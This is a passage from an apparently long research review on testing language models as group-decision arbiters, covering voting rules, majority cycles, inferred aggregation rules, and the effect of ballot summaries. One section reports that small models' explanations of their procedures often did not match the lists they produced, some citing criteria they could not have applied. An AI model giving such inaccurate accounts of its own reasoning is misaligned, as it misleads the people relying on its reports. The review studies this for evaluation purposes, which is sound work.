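| The users | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| The model | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the users kept the decision, the models almost always explained which rule led to which option and asked which rule to use. When both users had the same favourite, the models still recommended it in 83% to 100% of cases. The models could evidently recognise that the choice of rule mattered, but they rarely held back a recommendation unless the prompt told them to ask.

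The models also differed in what they recommended. This table shows how often each model picked the option with the highest total when it committed to one. Nearly all the other choices were least-misery winners.

| Ratings and prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, not stated | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Real, not stated | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Synthetic, model decides | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
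| Real, model decides | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

These differences can't come from an inability to apply the rules. When Du named a rule, the models found the right winner in all 1,500 trials, which covered both rules on 250 synthetic profiles.

On real ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol's choices split almost evenly, and Qwen had the higher share of choices that maximised the total. A tester who used only synthetic ratings would have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol maximises the total, and much more reliably than Qwen. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to commit to a choice on about 70 of the 600 synthetic profiles, but even if it had picked the least-misery winner on all of them, its share would still have been about 84%.

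The study doesn't establish why the share fell. The synthetic ratings were random whole numbers from 0 to 10, while the real ones ran from half a star to five stars and came from people who had chosen to watch the films. A model might accept a lower total when the loss is small, for example, and small losses may be more common on the shorter scale. A tester should check an inferred rule on real preferences before attributing it to a model.

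The models didn't always repeat their choices either. When Du ran an identical prompt twice, the recommendation changed in 8.0% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10.0% for Qwen and 20.4% for Claude. When Du presented the same numbers as ratings of restaurants or travel options, the recommendation changed in 14.4% to 24.0% of cases.

These repeats help test whether a model is switching between rules at random. If Qwen picked the highest total 60% of the time regardless of the ratings, two answers to the same prompt would differ 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. They actually differed 10% of the time, which suggests that the ratings largely determine which of the two winners Qwen picks, as they would if it were following some third rule.

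Du's profiles can't show how a model handles majority cycles, because they have only two users. With two users, one option beats another by majority only if at least one user prefers it and the other user doesn't prefer the alternative, and such majorities never form a cycle.

### Explanations that don't match the choices

Asking a model which rule it used seems easier than inferring the rule. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) tried this with four small open models in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*. They generated 1,500 groups of four people with random ratings of 25, 50 or 75 items, then asked each model to recommend ten items and explain its procedure. They compared the models' lists with those produced by four rules, scoring a perfect match as 1.

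With 25 items, Gemma 3's lists scored 0.95 against the "most pleasure" rule, which picks the items with the highest single ratings, and 0.91 against the "highest total" rule. But 74% of its explanations mentioned averaging the ratings, which would give the same list as the highest total because everyone rated every item. With 50 items, 84% mentioned averaging, and most pleasure was still the closest match. Llama 3.1's lists for 25 items were closest to the highest total, at 0.92, but 76% of its explanations referred to popularity without defining it.

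Some explanations mentioned criteria that the models could hardly have applied. As the number of items rose from 25 to 75, the share of Mistral NeMo's explanations that mentioned diversity rose from 11% to 64%. The items were identified only by number, so the model had no information about them except their ratings.

Even a random list scored about 0.67 with 25 items, so the scores should be read against that baseline. Phi-4's lists for those groups scored 0.91 against both the highest total and most pleasure, so they don't show which rule describes it better. A mismatch between a model's explanation and its list doesn't prove that the explanation was false, because the model might try to average the ratings and make mistakes, as small models often do with larger groups. Either way, the tester can't use the explanation as evidence of the rule without calculating what that rule would have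 chosen.

### Efficiency and equality in handing out work

A similar problem arises when researchers infer a model's values from how it distributes resources. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models assign a series of questions to 12 smaller models, treating each question as a job. Efficiency was the number of correct answers divided by their cost. Fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so 1 meant that every recipient got the same number of jobs. The overall score multiplied the two. The table compares the highest- and lowest-scoring models with three simple strategies:

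| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours whoever has had the fewest jobs | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Favours those with the best results so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Picks at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models had a strong utilitarian tendency, putting output ahead of equality. All 20 did distribute jobs less equally than random choice. But none reached 60% of the efficiency of the strategy that favoured the best results, so if they were following a utilitarian rule, they followed it badly. This may be partly because they saw only the three most recent rounds. The researchers also found that models with high rankings as chatbots tended to rely more on the recipients' initial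 ratings than on their actual results, and misplaced reliance on reputation can produce the same inequality as a utilitarian rule.

In another allocation task, however, all the models tested in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) discarded an item to avoid making anyone envious, although giving it away would have increased total welfare. Those models are now old.

Small changes to the prompt also affected the balance between fairness and efficiency. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to one sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening penalties for inequality raised fairness by an average of 0.08 across ten models and reduced efficiency. A tester should therefore report an inferred rule together with the prompt that produced it.

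### How people choose for a group

Ambuehl and Bernheim's experiment provides a human baseline. They recruited 405 students in Switzerland and showed each of them how groups of five workers ranked three ways of dividing up some tasks. The students then picked one of the three for each group. Some choices affected real workers. Symbols stood for the options, so the students couldn't favour the tasks they liked themselves.

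*Social Preferences over Ordinal Outcomes* (American Economic Review, 2026) compared each student's choices on 17 profiles with 22 rules and assigned the student the best-fitting rule, allowing for occasional random choices. About 62% of the students fitted rules with s above ½, which favour compromise by giving second place more than half the value of first. Fewer than 5% fitted a rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, and about 1% fitted plurality. The matches were close, and 42% of students matched their assigned rule on every profile.

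Two of the profiles contained a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a:

| Ballots | Chose a | Chose b | Chose c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ranks a, b, c; 2 rank b, c, a; 2 rank c, a, b | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| 1 ranks a, b, c; 1 ranks b, a, c; 1 ranks b, c, a; 2 rank c, a, b | 73% | 15% | 13% |

In the first profile, c wins under Borda and has the fewest last places, while instant runoff elects b. In the second, all three options tie under Borda and Copeland, but a has only one last place and the others have two each. Most students agreed on a choice in both cases, even though the majorities didn't determine a winner.

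A preference for compromise can also change the choice for the three-bloc electorate. If second place is worth more than two-thirds of a point, b beats a, because the fewest voters rank b last. An arbiter that picks b would depart from plurality, Borda and instant runoff, but its choice would fit the way many people choose for others.

The students' rules were fairly stable. Classifications based on the work tasks predicted choices about political donations with a score of 0.76, compared with 0.65 when the researchers assigned students to rules at random in the same proportions. But the students' choices depended on information about options they couldn't choose. In one profile, three workers preferred b to a and two preferred a to b, but one of those two ranked b last, below c. When c was available, 63% of students chose a. When c was unavailable but still appeared in the rankings, 57% did.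 When c disappeared from the rankings too, fewer than 1% chose a.

The baseline shows what people do, which isn't necessarily what an arbiter should do. It also comes from rankings, so it isn't directly comparable with Du's results from ratings. Giving a model the same 17 profiles would allow a direct comparison.

### Scoring an unnamed rule

Social choice theorists haven't agreed on a best voting rule, as *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) points out, so a tester who doesn't name a rule can't fairly use a single rule as the answer key. It is better to report how often the arbiter agrees with each of several rules, and how often a random choice would. The tester can still mark some answers wrong, such as choosing option A when every voter prefers option B.

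A good way to test an inferred rule is to find the rule that best fits an arbiter's choices on some profiles and check its predictions on others, as Ambuehl and Bernheim did. The second set should include cyclic profiles with no Condorcet winner, because all rules that always elect a Condorcet winner make the same choice whenever one exists. For example, an arbiter that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise picks the first option on the list would look like a perfect follower of Copeland's rule if the test left out these profiles.

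If the predictions fail, the arbiter may be using more than one rule, like the mixed rankings in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Repeating each profile helps distinguish an arbiter that switches rules at random from one that adapts its rule to the profile, since only the first will give different answers to the same ballots.

Designers may intend a system to change its rule from group to group. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026) describes a system that calculates recommendations under six named rules, then uses a language model trained on people's judgements to choose among them for each group. In a study with 284 participants, its recommendations got the highest average rating for group consensus. A test that required the same rule for every group would penalise this system for working as designed. But the system can record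 which rule it used, unlike an arbiter that never names one, so a tester can check each recommendation against the ratings.

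## Showing the arbiter full ballots or a summary

A tester can give an arbiter the full ballots, or count the votes first and put only the results in the prompt. In practice, an arbiter may get only a paragraph about what people think. If an arbiter working from a summary misses a cycle in the preferences, the summary may have left the cycle out.

### Six ways to present one electorate

Here is the three-bloc electorate in six forms:

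| Form | What the prompt contains | Enough to apply | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ballot | 100 separate rankings | Any rule | Appears after counting |
| Count of each ranking | 35 rank a, b, c; 33 rank b, c, a; 32 rank c, a, b | Any rule that treats voters alike | Appears after a few additions |
| Pairwise table | a over b, 67–33; b over c, 68–32; c over a, 65–35 | Copeland, Borda, Kemeny | Visible at once |
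| Borda totals | a 102, b 101, c 97 | Borda | Not visible |
| First-choice shares | a 35%, b 33%, c 32% | Plurality | Not visible |
| Prose | "Voters are split three ways, with a slightly ahead" | Plurality at most | Not visible |

*Complexities of Majority Voting* calls the second form an anonymous profile. The last row depends entirely on the wording. A sentence that named all three majorities would show the cycle, but the arbiter would also need vote counts to compute Borda scores.

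The Borda totals suggest a near-tie between a and b, with c close behind. In fact, every majority in this electorate is about two to one. The totals fit a very different electorate equally well:

| Ranking | Three blocs | Second electorate |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 35 | 19 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 16 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 16 |
| b, c, a | 33 | 17 |
| c, a, b | 32 | 16 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 16 |

In the second electorate, a beats both b and c by 51 to 49, and b beats c by 52 to 48, so there is no cycle and the contests really are close. But in both electorates, the same number of voters rank each option first, second and last, so the Borda totals are also the same. An arbiter that sees only these figures can't tell the two electorates apart, however capable it is.

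### Fishburn's three classes

In 1977, Peter Fishburn sorted voting rules by the information they need. Rules in C1 need only the majority relation, while rules in C2 also need the number of votes in each pairwise contest. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) gives Copeland as an example of C1 and ranked pairs as an example of C2. Borda and Kemeny are also in C2. C3 contains all other rules, including plurality and instant runoff.

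A rule in a higher class doesn't necessarily need more data. Plurality needs only one number per option, its count of first choices, but a pairwise table doesn't contain those counts. Suppose that in the second electorate three voters switch from a, c, b to b, a, c, and three others switch from b, c, a to c, a, b. The switches cancel out in every pairwise contest, so the table stays the same. But the first-choice counts for a, b and c change from 35, 33 and 32 to 32, 33 and 35. The plurality winner changes from a to c, and the instant-runoff winner changes from a to b.

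The three-bloc electorate is an exception. The winning sides of its three pairwise contests total 200 votes, the most that 100 voters can produce when the majorities form a cycle, so every voter must agree with exactly two of the majorities. The 33 voters who prefer b to a must therefore rank b, c, a, and the other blocs' rankings follow in the same way. An arbiter could work out every ballot from the pairwise table and find the plurality winner. A tester who used only this electorate might wrongly conclude that a pairwise table is always enough.

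If voters can rank options as equal, the table should show the votes on both sides and not just the margins. Ding and colleagues compare two versions of minimax, a rule that elects the option whose worst defeat is smallest. One version measures a defeat by its margin and the other by the number of votes on the winning side. In the Govan ward of Glasgow in 2007, the margin version would have elected Dornan and the winning-votes version would have elected Flanagan. The two versions picked different winners in 9% of 6,050 online polls without a Condorcet winner.

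### The cost of counting

Full ballots keep every voter's ranking, but with three options, an arbiter that reads 100 ballots has to make 300 pairwise comparisons. If it is given the number of voters with each ranking instead, it needs only three additions. These counts help much less when there are many options, because nearly every voter may then have a different ranking. A pairwise table for ten options has 45 rows, however many voters there are.

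A summary table makes the task easier because most of the counting is already done. If the prompt states that c beats a by 65 to 35, an arbiter asked for the majority preference can copy the answer. Borda totals leave the arbiter even less to decide, because whoever included them has already chosen the voting rule.

The arrangement of the data matters even when the information is identical. When Waterschoot and colleagues tested whether small models could apply a rule to a group's ratings, they gave Phi-4 the groups with 50 items in three formats:

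| Ratings | Grouped by item | Grouped by user | Table with a row per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 59% | 58% |
| 200 | 53% | 24% | 45% |
| 400 | 40% | 16% | 40% |

All four rules in the study combine the ratings of one item at a time, so grouping by item puts the relevant numbers next to each other. That probably explains the advantage, although the experiment didn't test this. With only about 80 groups in each row, the gap between 53% and 45% could be chance, but the gap between 40% and 16% is too large to be chance.

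A list of ballots is organized by voter, which was the worst arrangement for the larger groups. A tester could rearrange the votes without counting them, by listing every voter's choice between a and b, then every voter's choice between b and c, and so on. If an arbiter does much better with this version, it can count votes but has trouble collecting them from separate ballots.

### Counting over long prompts

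Larger models have similar trouble with longer inputs. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests models on long lists of short texts that fall into a few categories, with questions such as which category is the most common. With 128,000 tokens of input, most models scored below 50%. Labelling every text with its category raised four models' scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 percentage points. The models' main difficulty was therefore finding and counting the relevant items, which an arbiter also has to do with ballots.

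Some models left many questions unanswered. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right. Its successor, GPT-5.2, attempted only 32% but got 52.8% of those right. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5 scored about 37% and GPT-5.2 about 17%. Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of the questions because it used up its output limit while reasoning.

*Oolong* also gives partial credit for numerical answers, so a count that is off by one earns 75%. That is too generous for an arbiter when the vote is close.

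Other tests point the same way:

- *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* found that reasoning before answering raised counting accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over texts of up to 20,000 tokens. Accuracy still fell when large counts coincided with long texts, and the largest count was only 20.
- In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), the best model got 92.3% on questions about a single document but 75.5% on questions that combined several, both at 128,000 tokens.
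- *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. Many did well on the basic tasks, but performance fell sharply for all of them as the tasks got harder.

These models are no longer the newest, so current ones may handle longer inputs. The test inputs are also far longer than the ballots from a small election. A hundred rankings of three options take up about 1,000 tokens. But PrefLib's sushi survey, with 5,000 rankings of ten options, would fill roughly 100,000 tokens.

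### Supplying the count

*Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published comparison of full data and a summary. It turned *Oolong*'s records into decisions between two options, such as handling a problem immediately if more than 100 users reported an error and otherwise continuing to monitor it. The models received either the full records or a statistic that a program had computed from them. The statistic was either exact or an estimate that needed much less memory to compute.

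| What the model received | Tasks | Qwen 3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full records, best prompt | 94 | 57.4% | 79.8% |
| Estimate | Same 94 | 96.8% | 100% |
| Estimate | 3,969 | 89.0% | 99.2% |
| Exact figure | 3,969 | 93.0% | 100% |

The 94 tasks are those whose records fit within the prompt limit. With the full records, Qwen did little better than random guessing, which would be right half the time.

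The last two rows separate the model's own errors from those caused by the summary. Qwen was wrong 7% of the time even with the exact figure, and replacing that figure with an estimate raised its error rate by 4 percentage points. Gemma made no mistakes with the exact figure, so its 0.8% error rate with the estimate was due entirely to the summary.

Song and colleagues also replaced the statistic with a false one that implied the opposite decision. Qwen followed the false statistic 92.8% of the time, and Gemma followed it every time. This shows that the models used the number they were given, so a mistake in a summary is likely to carry over into the arbiter's answer.

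On a subset of 1,200 tasks, both models got everything right when they wrote a program to process the records. If an arbiter can run code, there may be little reason to give it a summary.

### Summaries in prose

Prose summaries are the hardest kind to check, because they can leave people out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) studied summaries of opinions on ten questions about technology and public policy. For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion and on other qualities. The researchers used the ratings to train a small scoring model, then had 18 language models summarise the opinions.

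For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Those who said yes got lower representation scores with every summarising model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as much as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. For opinions that a program picked out as unusually worded or argued, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. When the researchers formed groups at random, the gap was at most 0.002.

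The best and worst of the 18 models differed by only about 0.07 in overall score, so these gaps are larger than they look. The measure is rough, since the scoring model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's. The finding that minorities fared worse is more convincing because it held under two definitions that picked out mostly different people, but being in a minority under either definition is not the same as losing a vote.

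A prose summary is most dangerous when it drops a group completely, because that can hide a cycle. In the three-bloc electorate, the smallest bloc is the 32 voters who rank c, a, b. If a summary left them out, a would beat b by 35 to 33, b would beat c by 68 to 0, and a would beat c by 35 to 33. The cycle would disappear, leaving the ranking a, b, c. If the summary only gave these voters less weight, counting each as a tenth of a voter, c would still beat a by 36.2 to 35 and the cycle would remain.

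### Combining opinions before writing

One remedy is to combine the opinions first and use a language model only to write up the result. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tried this with film reviews. A language model recorded whether each critic liked or disliked aspects such as the plot and the pacing. A program then found the set of verdicts that disagreed as little as possible with the critics overall, and another model put it into words. The researchers compared this with a method in which the model combined the reviews as it wrote. GPT-4.1 scored both kinds of summary from 1 to 10:

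| Writing model | Coverage of opinions: combined while writing | Coverage of opinions: combined first | Showing disagreement: combined while writing | Showing disagreement: combined first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| LLaMA 8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

Combining the ballots before showing them to the arbiter greatly improved the results of the two LLaMA models but made little difference to Qwen's. It made GPT-5 worse at showing disagreement, perhaps because the program had already resolved much of it.

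Summarizing the ballots can hide a cycle from the arbiter. A program that settles each pair separately will return the three blocs' majorities, including the cycle. A program that applies the Kemeny rule will return a ranking, so the arbiter won't see that most voters prefer c to a.

Another approach is to select real opinions instead of summarising them. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared ways of doing this on Americans' opinions about protests. On controversial questions, selecting the opinions with the most approvals left out about as many people as random selection did, or more, where people were left out if they approved of none of the selected opinions. Methods designed for proportional representation left out fewer people, especially when they selected only a few opinions.

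One such standard, *justified representation*, protects any group that approves of a common opinion and makes up at least 1/k of the participants, where k is the number of opinions selected. At least one member of the group must approve of something in the selection. If each of the three blocs approves only of its own ranking, a selection of three protects only the bloc of 35, because the threshold is 33⅓. A selection of four lowers the threshold to 25 and protects all three. The arbiter would still need to know the size of each bloc, because the same three rankings would produce no cycle if the blocs had 60, 20 and 20 voters.

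### A crossed design

To find out whether the summary or the arbiter is responsible for an error, a tester can present the same profile in several forms and ask the same question each time. No published test appears to do this with majority cycles, but the comparison by Song and colleagues provides most of the structure. A reasonable set of forms would be:

1. Every ballot.
2. An exact pairwise table.
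3. Exact Borda totals.
4. A prose summary by a language model.
5. A pairwise table with one majority reversed.

Each form needs two answer keys. The first gives the true majority, computed from the ballots. The second gives the answer that the form itself supports, which may be "cannot be determined". A program can compute both keys for every form except prose. For a prose summary, several people who haven't seen the ballots can produce the second key by reading the summary and writing down which majorities it implies.

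Suppose the question is whether more of the three-bloc voters prefer a or c. The true answer is c, and these are some of the possible results:

| Form | Answer it supports | Arbiter's answer | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ballot | c | a | Arbiter |
| Pairwise table | c | a | Arbiter |
| Borda totals | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | Summary |
| Borda totals | Cannot be determined | a | Both |
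| Reversed table | a | a | Summary |
| Reversed table | a | c | Arbiter, although the answer is true |

In the fourth row, the summary left out the answer, and the arbiter made one up. In the last row, the arbiter misread the table or relied on something else, such as a memory of a similar example. A test that used only the key from the ballots would give the arbiter full marks there.

Comparing an arbiter's answers from the full ballots and from the pairwise table helps explain why it missed a cycle. If it reports the cycle from the table but not from the ballots, it probably has trouble counting. If it turns even the table into a ranking, counting can't be the reason. The table is also much shorter than the ballots, so the tester should include a version of the table padded with irrelevant text to the same length.

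The second electorate from earlier in this section is a useful control because it has the same Borda totals as the three blocs. A prompt that gives only the totals is therefore identical for both, but the correct answer is c for one electorate and a for the other. An arbiter that always answers a or c from the totals will average 50% across the two, while one that sees the full ballots can get both right.

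In another version, the tester can give the arbiter both the ballots and the reversed table and ask what the ballots show. An arbiter that reports a over c has trusted the table without checking it against the ballots. The tester should also run this version with a correct table, because an arbiter that ignores every table would otherwise appear to have checked it.
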